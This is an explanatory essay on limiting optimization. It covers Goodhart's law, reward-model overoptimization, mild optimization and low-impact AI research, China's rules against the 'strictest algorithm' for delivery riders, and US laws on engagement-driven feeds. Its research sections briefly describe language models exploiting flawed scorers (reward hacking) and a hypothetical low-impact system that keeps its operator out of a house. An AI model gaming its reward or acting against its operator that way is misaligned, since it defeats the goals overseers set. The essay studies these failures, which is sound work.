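# Requiring AI systems not to optimize to the extreme: laws, contracts and the research on mild optimization

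## What it means to limit optimization

Optimization is the search for the option that scores best on some measure. A route planner optimizes when it compares roads by travel time. Training a language model is also optimization, because it adjusts billions of numbers inside the model to raise the score of its outputs. Most engineering effort goes into making such searches stronger, but a smaller body of law and research aims to limit them. In 2021 China told food-delivery platforms not to use the "strictest algorithm" on their couriers. AI researchers, worried about quite different dangers, have designed systems that choose at random among good options (quantilizers) or that are penalized for departing from ordinary behaviour. The worry in both cases is that a score stops measuring what people cared about when it is optimized too far.

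A system's objective is the quantity that people build or train it to maximize. Often nobody can measure what they really want, so the objective is a proxy, a measurable stand-in. For example, a school wants its pupils to learn, but learning is hard to measure, so the head teacher tracks test scores. At first this works well enough, because teachers who explain fractions better get better scores. If the head keeps pressing for higher scores, teachers spend lessons only on past papers, weak pupils stay at home on test day, and scores keep rising while the children learn less. This is over-optimization, which means pushing a proxy so far that what people want gets worse while the proxy still improves.

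A maximizer is a system that always picks the option with the highest expected score. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) write the simplest version as arg max f(a), which returns the action that the function f scores highest. The formula has no term for how strange that action is or how little its score exceeds the next best.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured when further optimization starts to do harm. Because human judgements are expensive to collect, a large reward model (a learned scorer that predicts which outputs people prefer) stood in for the humans. The researchers trained much smaller reward models to imitate it, then optimized a language model against these proxies. The large model's score rose, peaked and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. When they drew n answers and kept the one with the highest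 proxy score, a method called best-of-n, the large model's score followed the curve R = d(α − βd), where d grows with the language model's distance from its starting point, α sets the early gain and β the later loss. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. The researchers chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws, and it then predicted the results for 60,000.

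### Four ways a proxy fails

The general pattern is called Goodhart's law. In 1975, Charles Goodhart remarked about monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody uses it for control. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) traces how Keith Hoskin reworded the remark and Marilyn Strathern popularised it. The best-known version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

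Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. In the regressional form, the proxy equals the goal plus some noise, so selecting for a high score partly selects for noise. A basketball team picked on height alone will play a little worse than its height suggests. In the extremal form, the highest scores lie outside the range where anyone checked the proxy, as with a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limit. In the causal form, the proxy and the goal are correlated, but changing the proxy doesn't change the goal, just as carrying an umbrella does not bring rain. The adversarial form involves other agents with their own aims. In the standard example, which may be a legend, the British authorities in India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

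Regressional failure is the mildest form. If the goal and the noise are independent and both follow a normal distribution, the real share of any apparent gain is Var(goal) / (Var(goal) + Var(noise)). When the two variances are equal, half of the gain is real. Under this form alone, more pressure always helps, but by less than the score suggests. Gao and colleagues point out that their falling curve must therefore come from one of the other forms or from noise with a different distribution.

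El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the result of optimizing a proxy depends on how likely very large errors in the proxy are. If they are likely enough, the top of the ranking fills with options that the proxy has badly misjudged, and excellent options become hard to find among them. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law weak when further optimization is useless for the goal and strong when it does harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi add a benign case, in which the goal has a fatter tail than the error and further optimization remains worthwhile.

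Demski and Garrabrant suggest that the four forms tend to appear in roughly this order as optimization gets stronger: regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial. Regressional failure comes from noise, which is present from the first act of selection. Causal failure requires somebody to intervene on the proxy rather than only use it to choose. Extremal failure occurs once the search is strong enough to reach unfamiliar cases. In language-model training, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), this happens when strong optimization moves the model towards outputs that were scarce in the scorer's training data, where superficial features dominate the score. Adversarial failure comes last because a strategy that manipulates the score is usually rare in a very large space, and a weak search will not find it. People who mean to game a measure also have reason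 to wait until the trial period is over. A pilot run at low optimization pressure is therefore poor evidence about what happens at full pressure.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* criticizes the fourfold list. It argues that "adversarial" is too broad to be of much use and doubts that Goodhart's remark was ever about regressional noise. Limiting optimization does not correct plain noise, so where noise is the only problem, a limit just reduces performance. The case for a limit has to rest on the other three forms, or on errors with very fat tails.

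### Mild optimization, low impact and better objectives

Mild optimization means pursuing an objective without searching for the most extreme way to satisfy it. In a research agenda on machine learning safety, Taylor et al. (2016) say informally that the system should "not try so hard", and that its plans should be clever enough without being as clever as possible. A modest goal does not guarantee this. In their example, a system told to make only 1,000 paperclips could still spend every resource within reach on making sure the count is right.

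Ad hoc limits on optimization are common. Engineers halt training early so that a model does not fit its training data too closely, and game designers cut the number of moves a chess program looks ahead so that people can enjoy playing it. But Taylor et al. could not find a general way to measure optimization, and there is still no common unit for it. Without one, it is unclear how to penalise an excess. Gao and colleagues later ran into a similar problem. Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) moved their model much further from its starting point than best-of-n did for a comparable gain, so they advise against using that distance to compare the two methods.

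Low impact is a different property from limited optimization, though the two are easy to confuse. A low-impact system changes little in the world. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) write its objective as U = u − μR, where u scores the task, R measures how much the world differs from one in which nobody switched the system on, and μ sets the weight of the penalty. To compute R, they propose comparing the two worlds on millions or billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing prices in Shanghai.

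A low-impact system that maximizes U still optimizes to the extreme. *Mild optimization*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, uses the example of a system whose operator wants one car painted pink. The low-impact version paints the car and then searches without end for ways to bring its side effects closer to zero, which makes any flaw in the definition of R more likely to affect what it does. Taylor et al. describe such a flaw, in which a system builds a house for its operator and then keeps the operator out because a person living there would change the world too. The mild version paints the car and stops, but it might settle on an easy method with large side effects. The entry recommends making a system both low-impact and mild.

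A third approach is to write a better objective, so that the system aims at the right thing. *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) proposes using privacy, legality and non-deception as hard constraints that rule out some actions. The system then takes whichever remaining action scores highest on softer qualities such as helpfulness and style. This last step is still an arg max, so the system optimizes as hard as before among the actions that remain. If the constraints fail to exclude a bad action, the system will take it whenever it scores highest.

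*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves a lower bound on how much information about human preferences an objective must contain to be safe without limits on optimization. The proof concerns an idealised agent that knows its environment and maximizes a fixed score over outcomes. The bound is roughly the number of bits needed to pick out one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of safe alternatives the designer must list because most outcomes will prove unreachable. In the paper's example of an agent that maintains a company's software, each outcome might take terabytes to pick out, and the designer might have to list millions or billions of them. The proof assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. This is a strong assumption, since someone who dislikes one blackout will dislike the next. A second theorem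 lets whole groups of outcomes share a value but still treats the groups as independent of one another. The bound is best read as a reason to doubt that a better objective will be enough by itself.

Marklund and colleagues also use the same model to make a case for moderation, which they call Goldilocks' law. They show that, however little information about preferences the designer can supply, some objective combined with some amount of optimization pressure above zero will do better than acting with no information. Their proof shows that this amount exists but doesn't help an operator find it. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, because that would require an exact description of the goal, and developers use a proxy because they lack one. They conclude that developers should leave a safety margin by stopping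 training early or restricting what the model can represent. Gao and colleagues were able to find the peak in their experiments because they had supplied the true score themselves.

If we don't know how wide a margin needs to be, we will sometimes make it far too wide. In Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) expect that systems which optimize "less strongly" in general would lose too much performance to be worth having. They see more promise in limiting only how far ahead training rewards a system for planning.

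### Six things a rule can limit

A limit on optimization has to apply to some part of the AI system or to what it produces, and there are six possible targets.

- The objective itself: a regulator forbids a video app to train its recommendations on minutes watched.
- The data the system may use: a shop's pricing program may see the stock level but not the customer's home address.
- The target it aims at: a warehouse sets its packing quota at a pace the average worker can keep up, and the scheduling software earns no credit for beating it.
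- Its distance from ordinary behaviour: a developer charges a language model a penalty, during training, for text that its earlier version would hardly ever have written (the usual yardstick is KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another).
- The effort it spends searching: a chess program for beginners looks only two moves ahead.
- The results it produces: a city caps the fare a ride-hailing app may charge in a storm, whatever calculation led to the fare.

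Limits on the target, the distance and the effort are attempts at mild optimization. A limit on the objective is part of the search for better objectives, and the low-impact penalty is an ambitious limit on results. Data limits are harder to classify because they narrow what the search can exploit without weakening the search itself. Marklund and colleagues interpret early stopping, and training that keeps a model near its starting point, as ways of restricting how much the system learns about its environment, so the boundary between data and effort is less sharp than it appears in the list.

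### Specify, audit, enforce

A limit can be sound in principle and still fail as a rule. It has to pass three separate tests.

A limit is specified if two competent people with the same facts about a system would agree on whether it complies. A rule this precise can still limit the wrong thing. In *MONA*, Farquhar and colleagues (2025) compare several safety methods and note that distance from a safe starting policy, which a developer can calculate, has no fixed relation to risk. For quantilizers, they describe the opposite problem, that it is hard to assess what counts as "good enough".

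Auditing a limit means finding out whether the operator keeps to it, using the access an outsider can realistically get. Enforcing it means attaching a consequence that leaves the operator worse off for breaking the limit than for keeping to it, and having somebody with the power and the will to impose that consequence.

A rule can be specific, verifiable or enforceable without being the other two. A limit of 10,000 training steps is specific, but an inspector cannot check it without the training logs. Any passenger with a receipt can check a fare cap, but companies will break it if the fine is smaller than the surcharges they collect on one stormy evening. An order to use a "reasonable" algorithm specifies almost nothing, but a regulator with enough leverage may still use it to change what companies do, since they will try to guess what the regulator wants.

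## China's ban on the "strictest algorithm" in food delivery

In 2021 Chinese regulators objected to a feedback loop between the software that set food-delivery deadlines and the riders who had to meet them. They described the fault in two vague phrases and left the platforms to work out the remedy. Over the next five years, trade bodies, standards officials and the platforms added specific numbers.

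### A forecast that became a deadline

A delivery app predicts how long each order will take and uses the prediction to set the rider's deadline. Huxiu's *红灯停表之后，外卖平台还要从哪里抢时间？* (2026) explains that the app learns from past orders, whose recorded times already include any time earlier riders spent at red lights and in traffic jams. Suppose a trip takes 32 minutes when the rider obeys traffic laws, but the app allows 30. Riders run a red light or two and arrive in 29. The app records these 29-minute trips, and after enough of them it predicts 29 minutes for everyone, so later riders have to break more rules to keep up. This can happen even if nobody at the platform wants riders to take risks. The prediction was a reasonable estimate of the time a rider needs until riders' pay came to depend on beating it.

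In September 2020 the state-owned magazine Renwu described the result in an investigation, which the blog Chuang (2020) translated into English. The longest time a rider could get for a 3 km delivery was 60 minutes in 2016, 45 in 2017 and 38 in 2018. One Beijing rider had always had at least 32 minutes for a 2 km delivery until a day in October 2019, when the app gave him 30, and the limit never returned to 32. A Shanghai rider who rode against the traffic on almost every order estimated that it saved him five minutes each time. Another rider estimated that obeying every traffic law would halve the number of orders he could deliver. Sun Ping, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, calls this rule-breaking an "inverse algorithm".

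The 38 minutes allowed for a three-kilometre delivery also cover the wait for the kitchen, the lift and the walk to the door, so riders have to travel faster than the overall average of less than 5 km/h. They can't speed up the kitchen, so when the limit shrinks, they have to spend less time on the road.

The loop was probably not the only cause. A former station manager told Renwu that Meituan, the largest platform, had sent him "speed up" notices three times between 2016 and 2019, so people were also tightening the limits on purpose. *How Food Delivery Workers Shaped Chinese Algorithm Regulations* (Sheehan and Du, 2022) reports that Meituan and its rival Ele.me together held almost 98% of the market and competed on speed. Renwu's figures don't show how much of the fall came from the software's learning and how much from managers. Better training data would therefore be only a partial remedy,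 because managers could still cut deadlines.

In 2017, Shanghai alone already had 117 traffic accidents involving parcel couriers and food riders, which killed 9 people and injured 134, according to Sina Online's *Delivery rider's solution* (2020).

### "Strictest" and "the middle"

The platforms responded to Renwu's report within about a day. Sixth Tone's *After Viral Exposé, China's Takeout Platforms Vow to 'Do Better'* reports that Meituan promised riders an eight-minute buffer and Ele.me added a button that let customers grant five or ten extra minutes. Critics said Ele.me had made its customers responsible for the problem.

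On 26 July 2021, seven national bodies, including the market regulator, the internet regulator, the police ministry and the official trade union federation, responded with ten points of guidance. The central instruction in the official English summary, Xinhua's *Chinese market regulator improves protection of food delivery workers* (2021), is that the "strictest algorithm" should not be used "as an assessment requirement". Platforms were to set their requirements by methods such as 算法取中, literally "the algorithm taking the middle", and to relax delivery limits "appropriately".

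The guidance defines neither phrase. *Connecting some of the dots before Meituan sheds $60 bln in valuation*, published in the newsletter Pekingnology, printed the Chinese text beside a full translation. It translated 算法取中 as "algorithm selection", but its author said they were unsure of both terms. Sheehan and Du prefer "moderate algorithm".

An engineer who wanted to comply would have to decide what "the middle" means. It could be the median of past trips, the midpoint between the fastest and the slowest, the middle one of several forecasts, or a compromise between riders and customers. These readings lead to very different deadlines. The median is perhaps the most natural reading, but it works badly because half of comparable past trips took longer and would have been late. If most riders already speed, the median trip is also a speeding trip, so a deadline based on it would keep riders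 speeding.

The word "strictest" has a different weakness, which is that a platform can nearly always point to a harsher algorithm it decided not to use. The ban also covers only how platforms assess riders, so it doesn't stop a platform from promising customers the fastest delivery time its software can find.

The next point of the same guidance gives exact numbers. A rider who has delivered for more than four hours without a break should get a fatigue alert and no new orders for 20 minutes. Practice in Shanghai five years later was much looser, according to the Shanghai market regulator's *对市十六届人大四次会议第0958号代表建议的答复* (2026), a reply to a city legislator. Taobao Flash, which like Ele.me belongs to Alibaba, reminded riders to rest after four hours but forced them offline for 20 minutes only after eleven. Meituan sent its first reminder after eight hours and logged riders off at twelve. The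 regulator listed these figures without objecting to them. The exact rule on rest therefore worked no better than the vague one on algorithms, and arguably worse.

### How the rule acquired numbers

A month after the guidance, the internet regulator published a draft regulation on recommendation algorithms that also covered software for dispatching workers. As a result, Meituan and Ele.me had to describe their algorithms in a new public registry. Meituan wrote that it takes four estimates of the delivery time and shows the longest on the order page. Ele.me wrote that it does not adopt the minimum time. An employee at one of the two companies confirmed to Sheehan and Du that changing the delivery algorithms had become a top engineering priority, even though the guidance had not defined "strictest algorithm".

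Neither company, though, took the middle. The longest of four estimates is an extreme, only one that favours the rider. Ele.me's wording would allow the second-shortest. There is also a limit to what Meituan's method can do, which is easy to see when written out:

T = max(t₁, t₂, t₃, t₄)

Taking the maximum protects a rider when one estimate is unusually low. But if all four estimates are based on the same trips, and those trips keep getting faster, all four fall, and so does T. Taking the maximum is a useful way to slow this loop, but a number that doesn't depend on past trips is needed to stop it.

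In 2023 Shanghai's online-shopping chamber of commerce, guided by the city's commerce commission and traffic police, wrote a code under which platforms should allow at least 30 minutes for deliveries of up to 3 km and at least 45 minutes for those between 3 and 5 km. Any rider with a phone can check whether a platform complies, and the regulator reported in its *对市十六届人大四次会议第1220号代表建议的答复* (2026) that the main platforms had set 30 minutes as the shortest time against which they assess riders on short trips.

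The code's 30-minute minimum is not generous. It is eight minutes shorter than the 38-minute limit Renwu reported for 2018, and it equals the limit that one Chongqing rider began to see in 2019 for any delivery within 3 km. These figures are not quite comparable, because Renwu gave the longest limit and the code sets the shortest, which platforms may exceed. Still, the code seems to have held limits at about the level they had reached when the scandal broke. It most clearly helps on very short trips. One rider told Renwu about a 1 km order due in 20 minutes, including the time to prepare the food, and the code would have allowed ten more minutes.

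The Shanghai regulator responded to public concern that traffic violations kept shortening delivery-time estimates in its *对市十六届人大三次会议第0115号代表建议的答复* (2025). It wrote that platforms, under official guidance, had removed trips from their training data if the times were obviously too short or the rider had broken traffic rules. They had also replaced exact arrival times with ranges. Of all the measures, removing these trips most directly addresses the feedback loop, but how well it works depends on what the platforms can detect. An absurdly fast trip is easy to exclude, but a rider who gains five minutes by riding against the traffic produces a believable time, which stays in the data unless location records or the police reveal the offence. The regulator gave no threshold for "obviously too short".

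In December 2025 the national market regulator issued GB/T 46862-2025, *Basic requirements for service management of food delivery platform*. The "T" marks a recommended standard, which companies may adopt or ignore. Its main number is 15 km/h, the highest average speed that platforms should assume for an electric bike when they calculate delivery times (Cheng 2025, *New rules for food delivery sector*). Some platforms had been using 25 km/h, the upper limit. Meituan, JD and Taobao immediately said they would comply voluntarily.

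At an assumed speed of 15 km/h, a 3 km trip takes 12 minutes, compared with 7.2 minutes at 25 km/h. The difference of 4.8 minutes is about what the Shanghai rider said he gained by riding on the wrong side of the road. Over 5 km, the times are 20 and 12 minutes, a difference of 8 minutes.

Riding is only one part of the deadline, however:

deadline = distance / assumed speed + everything else

"Everything else" means the kitchen, the stairs, the security gate and any spare time. Under Shanghai's 30-minute minimum, a 3 km trip at 15 km/h leaves 18 minutes for it. The standard also calls for allowances for weather, road conditions, missing lifts and the number of orders a rider is carrying, but Cheng reports no figures for these, and the Shanghai regulator notes that the standard sets no total delivery time. For the same 3 km trip, a platform could lower its assumed speed from 25 to 15 km/h,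 cut 4.8 minutes from its kitchen allowance, and give the rider the same deadline as before. In August 2026 the same three companies promised again, at a meeting with the Beijing and Shanghai authorities, to assume a speed of 15 km/h, which raises doubts about whether they had fully kept the first promise.

### Red-light timers

That meeting, on 13 August, is better known for the platforms' promise to stop counting the time that riders spend at red lights. Meituan had been adding an estimated allowance for this since April 2022, according to *百万骑手将用上“等灯停表”，算法枷锁能否靠技术松绑？* (Lu, 2026). An estimate that is right on average is still wrong on most individual trips. In Huxiu's example, the model allows 40 seconds for a junction but the rider waits 100, so he loses the other 60 seconds from his own time.

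The new system instead measures how long each rider waits at red lights. The traffic police supply live signal data, the app matches them with the rider's position, direction and route, and the platform extends the deadline by the length of the wait. According to Sixth Tone's *China Tests Pausing Countdowns for Delivery Riders at Red Lights* (2026), the screen counts down to green, then shows the total wait and the new deadline. A rider with several orders gets the extra time on each.

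Let D be the deadline, T the trip time without the stop, and w the wait at the red light. Under a fixed deadline, a rider who stops has D − T − w to spare, and a rider who runs the light has D − T, so running it gains w. With the timer, a rider who stops has (D + w) − (T + w), which is also D − T, so running the light no longer helps him to be on time. It still gets him to his next order sooner, which matters to a rider who is paid by the order.

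The function adds little time per order. *让骑手等得起红灯，这事为什么无比重要？* (Fu, 2026) reports that the average order gained 71 seconds in Suzhou over the first 20 days and 54 seconds in Wuxi. In Beijing the average was 45 seconds over 4.24 million orders up to 5 November, according to Meituan figures in Xinhua's *从“红灯停表”看算法向善* (2026). Some waits can be much longer than these averages, since one Beijing rider mentions lights that last 180 seconds. The clock doesn't stop at some junctions, and the function only works with the platform's own navigation, so riders who prefer another map app have left it off.

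It isn't clear whether the customer's estimated delivery time changes too. Sixth Tone reported that platforms would adjust it in real time. But the head of Meituan's Beijing project told Han (2026), in *骑手不需再为等灯延时买单*, that the timer changes only the time used to assess the rider, because the customer's estimate already includes some slack. If he is right, a rider whom the platform counts as on time can still arrive later than the customer was told to expect, and the customer may complain or leave a bad review.

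Taobao Flash also runs the timers in some cities, but it argues for longer deadlines on every order. One of its managers told Xinhua that a minimum delivery time would stop platforms from continually shortening deadlines to compete. The manager said regulators in some cities were already testing a 30-minute minimum with good results, though the article gives no data for them. The argument is strong even though Taobao Flash is an interested party, because a platform that slows down alone loses customers to faster ones, and a common minimum would prevent that. It would also allow time for lifts, stairs and slow kitchens, which traffic-light timers don't account for.

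Deadlines have also become more flexible in bad weather. A rider in Tianjin told Xinhua (*From deadlines to rest stops*, 2026) that orders normally due in 30 minutes were given about 50 in heavy rain.

### No law on delivery times

None of these numbers is a legal limit. The legislator who wrote to the Shanghai regulator in 2026 asked for an official citywide minimum delivery time. The regulator replied in May that no national or local law or regulation sets specific requirements for delivery times. It said that making one would take a long time, so it considered initiatives and self-discipline pacts from trade associations more effective and practical.

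According to the same reply, the regulator can punish a platform for false advertising if the platform advertises a delivery speed it cannot achieve. But if the platform has the riders and warehouses to keep the promise, and usually does keep it, the regulator cannot call the advertisement illegal. Advertising law therefore protects customers from slow deliveries but does not help riders who have to deliver fast.

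The 2021 guidance had no legal force of its own either. TechNode's *China vows to improve food delivery labor rights* (2021) noted that such guidelines are not binding until regulations implement them. Hangzhou passed a binding city rule, the *杭州市网络餐饮外卖配送监督管理办法* (2023). It requires platforms to set "reasonable" time limits and lets officials propose corrections when an algorithm forces riders to break traffic law. But its fines of 500 to 5,000 yuan apply only to failures such as leaving a delivery contact off the order page. To punish anything else, officials must find an offence in another law.

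No platform is publicly known to have been fined for using the "strictest algorithm". In its replies, the Shanghai regulator describes holding joint guidance sessions, summoning platforms to talks and asking them to correct themselves. The city also encourages platforms and unions to bargain, and Ele.me has a company-wide channel for this.

The companies probably changed their practices more out of fear of the government than of this particular document. Chinese authorities were in the middle of a campaign against large technology firms, in which Meituan paid an antitrust fine of about $530 million. Meituan's market value fell by $60 billion on 26 and 27 July 2021, and Pekingnology notes that the press blamed both the guidance and the wider mood. Compliance of this kind lasts only as long as the fear does, and a company that has to guess what is required also decides for itself how much compliance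 is enough.

### Accidents, penalties and pay

The best outcome data come from Suzhou, where the timers started on 31 July 2026. By 25 August, riders' rate of red-light violations in the urban area had fallen by 27.5% and their accident rate by 12.4%, according to Xinhua's *East China province steps up efforts to make life safer, better* (2026). The fall in violations is easy to believe because the timer removes a main reason for running a light. The accident figure is much weaker evidence because it covers less than four weeks, and Xinhua gives no number of accidents, baseline period or comparison with another city. A typhoon also hit Suzhou in early August, and deliveries stopped for a while in some areas. Since 2025, Meituan had also been paying riders bonuses for not running red lights.

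No accident count comparable to Shanghai's 117 in 2017 appears to be public for later years, so nobody can say whether the 2021 guidance as a whole, or its ban on the "strictest algorithm", made riding safer.

Platforms have, at least officially, reduced or removed their fines for late delivery, according to the internet regulator's account in Xinhua's *From algorithms to social protection* (2026). Scores have partly replaced the fines. Meituan rates riders on activity, service, contribution and safety, and riders with low safety scores can lose orders. Lateness still seems to affect scores, because one of the August promises was that a slow restaurant would no longer lower a rider's service score.

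There is no published evidence either way on rider income. Han reports that some riders have taken more orders since the timers began, which might mean higher pay, but might also mean that they have already lost the extra time.

People raised this objection from the start. In 2020 a commenter on the social network Weibo predicted that riders given five or eight more minutes would use them to take more orders instead of slowing down. The platform can also add orders without asking riders, because its dispatch software looks for riders who can fit in another order without being late, and a later deadline makes more of them eligible. Lu reported before the launch that Meituan's system can use the red-light data to send orders first to riders with more time to spare. One rider who usually carries four orders at once worried that he would soon be carrying six or seven. In this case the software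 is still a maximizer, and it can use the extra time to raise the workload.

Huxiu fairly replies that more orders need not mean more danger. Delivering two meals to the same building takes hardly more riding than delivering one, and combining them saves the platform money without anyone speeding. Meituan has not published the figures that would show whether the extra orders are of this kind, such as how many orders riders carry at a time and how many they complete in an hour.

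A limit on the number of orders would deal with the problem more directly. An analyst quoted by Lu suggested letting riders set their own limit. The 2021 guidance only tells platforms to determine the right load "scientifically" and to consider safety when they assign several orders at once. Five years later, the national guidance still sets no number for how many meals a rider may carry, although delivery times in Shanghai now have a minimum in minutes.

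## Laws against feeds and chatbots built to hold attention

The feeds on TikTok, Instagram and YouTube compete for their users' time. Their recommenders, the software that picks what each person sees next, usually aim for engagement, the industry's word for watching, liking, commenting and coming back. Governments have tried to restrain recommenders in different ways. New York and California restrict the personal data that a child's feed may use, and the European Union requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the harm their feeds do. Some proposals for companion chatbots (AI programs that people talk to as they would to a friend or partner) explicitly address the objective of increasing engagement.

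### A definition based on data

In 2024, New York passed the SAFE for Kids Act and California passed SB 976, both laws against "addictive feeds" for people under 18. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1500 Definitions*, a feed is addictive if it recommends, selects or prioritizes posts from other users based on "information associated with the user or the user's device". California's wording is almost the same. Both states exempt search results, private messages and posts from accounts that the child has chosen to follow.

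Apart from the label, neither definition mentions addiction, engagement or time. Both would cover an app that used a child's viewing history to pick calmer videos at bedtime, but not one that showed every child the same video because hardly anyone can stop watching it. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *New York Becomes First State to Restrict Addictive Social Media Features* (2026), describes the New York act as covering feeds that "maximize user engagement". Legislators may well have had that in mind, but it isn't part of the statutory definition.

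In New York, a platform may not give a user such a feed until it has established that the user is an adult or obtained a parent's consent. It must still offer children the service without the personalized feed, and it may not send them notifications between midnight and 6 a.m. without a parent's consent. California's ban currently applies only when the platform actually knows that a user is a minor, but from January 2027 platforms will have to assess users' ages.

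California also requires platforms to give parents a setting that limits time on the addictive feed, with a default of one hour a day. This is the only part of either act that restricts how much attention a feed may take. Of the six targets for a limit, it applies to a result, so it doesn't restrict how the software fills the hour.

### Who has to comply

New York's law applies only to platforms on which addictive feeds are a "significant part" of the service. The state's attorney general set a numerical threshold for this in the final rules, released on 28 July 2026 and in force from 25 January 2027. According to the law-firm blog Inside Privacy, the rules cover a platform if its monthly active users spend at least 20% of their time there on addictive feeds over any six-month period. ZwillGen's *New York's Final Rules for Kids Set a New Benchmark* (2026) also gives the measure as time spent,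 but Crowell & Moring describes it as a share of "user traffic interactions".

The two measures can produce different results. Suppose people on a messaging app spend 10% of their time in its video feed but do half of their tapping and liking there. The app would be exempt if use were measured by time, but covered if it were measured by interactions. Measuring time also fits the purpose stated in the New York State Senate's bill text, which leaves out services whose users spend only a small part of their time on the feed.

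The 20% threshold determines which apps have to comply. If users spend 19% of their time in an app's feed, there is no limit on how absorbing that feed can be. An app at 21% could avoid the requirements by making its other features more absorbing. For example, if users spend 21 of every 100 minutes in the feed, another six minutes of chat would bring the feed's share down to 19.8%.

The same rules are much more exact about age checks. ZwillGen reports that a method may mistake at most 1% of children aged 8 to 13 for adults, and at most 15% of 17-year-olds. An accredited third party must test each method every year. New York could set these limits because a method's results can be compared with people's real ages, but no one has a comparable true value for how strongly a feed holds attention.

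### Holding attention without personal data

A platform can obey both laws and still choose videos because they keep people watching. Suppose it has three videos and two teenage users. One user would watch the skateboarding video for 60 seconds and the make-up video for 10, and the other would do the reverse. Both would watch the prank video for 40 seconds. With personal data, the platform shows each user their favourite and gets 60 seconds from each. Without that data, it compares average watch times, which are 35 seconds for skateboarding, 35 for make-up and 40 for the prank, so it shows both users the prank video.

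In symbols, let w be the time a person spends watching video v, and let x be the data the platform holds about that person:

- with personal data, the platform picks the v that maximizes E[w | v, x]
- without personal data, it picks the v that maximizes E[w | v]

Both rules maximize watching time. If the predictions are accurate, using the data can only raise the average, and in this example it rises from 40 seconds to 60. Removing the data therefore makes the search less effective but no milder. It also makes the app favour whatever holds almost everyone's attention.

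California's law is slightly less restrictive. Parents can set an unpersonalized feed as the default, but the platform may still use a child's age or status as a minor to select what appears in it, so it could apparently rank videos by how long minors as a group watch them.

The laws are better suited to preventing a child's feed from narrowing to one subject than to reducing her total screen time. If she lingers on three dieting videos, a feed that adapts to her history can show her more and more of them. Without that history, she would see another only if it were popular in general, she had searched for it, or she followed its maker.

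Under either act, a platform would still need a parent's consent if it ranked by how satisfied each child was likely to be instead of by watch time, because it would still be using the child's data.

### Is a personalized feed speech?

The platforms have mostly argued that these laws violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, challenged SB 976 as a whole in 2024. Edward Davila, a federal judge in San Jose, refused to block the feed rules because NetChoice had not shown that most of the feeds they cover express anything. The appeals court for the region, the Ninth Circuit, agreed in September 2025. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (Nelson, 2025), it placed feeds on a spectrum between those that express a platform's own message and those that reflect users' preferences. Where a feed falls depends on its design, so NetChoice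 could not argue the free-speech claim against the feed rules on behalf of its members.

Meta, TikTok and YouTube then sued separately, with evidence about their own systems. They relied on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision that treats content moderation, such as removing hate speech, as protected expression, much like a newspaper's decision to turn down an article. The companies argued that personalization is the same kind of editorial choice and can't be separated from moderation. YouTube, for example, described its feed as a message that the user will probably find the content "interesting and enriching". The companies also pointed out that people design and supervise the recommenders and chose engagement as the objective.

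California replied that the platforms tell users "we think you will like ____" and let software fill in the blank from the user's own behaviour. When a platform bans nudity, by contrast, a person has chosen the message.

Davila (2026) sided with the state on 5 August in *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*. He called a personalized feed "merely a mirror" of users' perceived interests. He wrote that a platform shows somebody cat videos because a model predicts that this person will watch them, not because its board thinks cats are good. He added that human involvement at various stages does not make a feed expressive, and that setting engagement as the goal is not expression either.

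He also found that moderation and personalization can be pulled apart. The platforms first remove or mark down material that breaks their rules and then rank what is left. Meta's ranking uses predictions such as p(like), p(comment) and p(video completion), the probabilities that a user will do each of these things, and combines them into one score. A simplified version might be:

score = a·p(like) + b·p(comment) + c·p(video completion) − penalty for disfavoured content

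SB 976 affects the three predictions, because they depend on the user's data, but not the penalty. The ruling seems right on this point, since a platform could replace each prediction with an average over all users and keep all its moderation rules.

The weights a, b and c are a harder problem for the state. Someone has to decide whether a comment is worth two likes or twenty, and a feed that favours comments will contain more arguments than one that favours finished videos. That choice looks at least a little like an editor's decision about what sort of newspaper to run. Davila would presumably answer that the weights convey no message about any particular subject, because they apply equally to posts about cats and posts about politics.

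The companies also argued that the law interferes with minors' right to receive information. YouTube hosts 20 billion videos, and a search box is a poor way to find something you don't know exists. Davila replied that the law removes nothing and that minors can still search. The legal commentator Clay Calvert sides with the companies in *A California Showdown Over Platforms' Expressive Rights* (2026), calling the ruling a blow to minors' ability to find lawful content efficiently. He has a point, because the data that leads one teenager into dieting videos also helps another find chess lessons.

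YouTube also called the law too vague, but its complaint was about the phrase "verified parent", which Davila thought clear enough. A definition based on what data goes into a feed makes it fairly clear what a company must do. It would be much harder to draft a ban on "too engaging" feeds that could survive a vagueness challenge.

The ruling isn't final, and Davila wrote that further evidence could still show that the provisions are unconstitutional. Later in August he declined to suspend them during the appeal because the companies had not shown that complying would irreparably harm them, according to MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026). The companies took their case to the Ninth Circuit in September, and California filed its reply in October, as MediaPost's *California To Court* (2026) reports. In the meantime, the state can enforce the feed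 rules.

New York's law faces a similar challenge. NetChoice sued in November 2026 and wants a federal judge to block the rules before they take effect on 25 January, according to *NetChoice sues to block New York's social media feed rules* (2026). A win for the state in California would help New York but not decide its case, because the two states are in different federal circuits.

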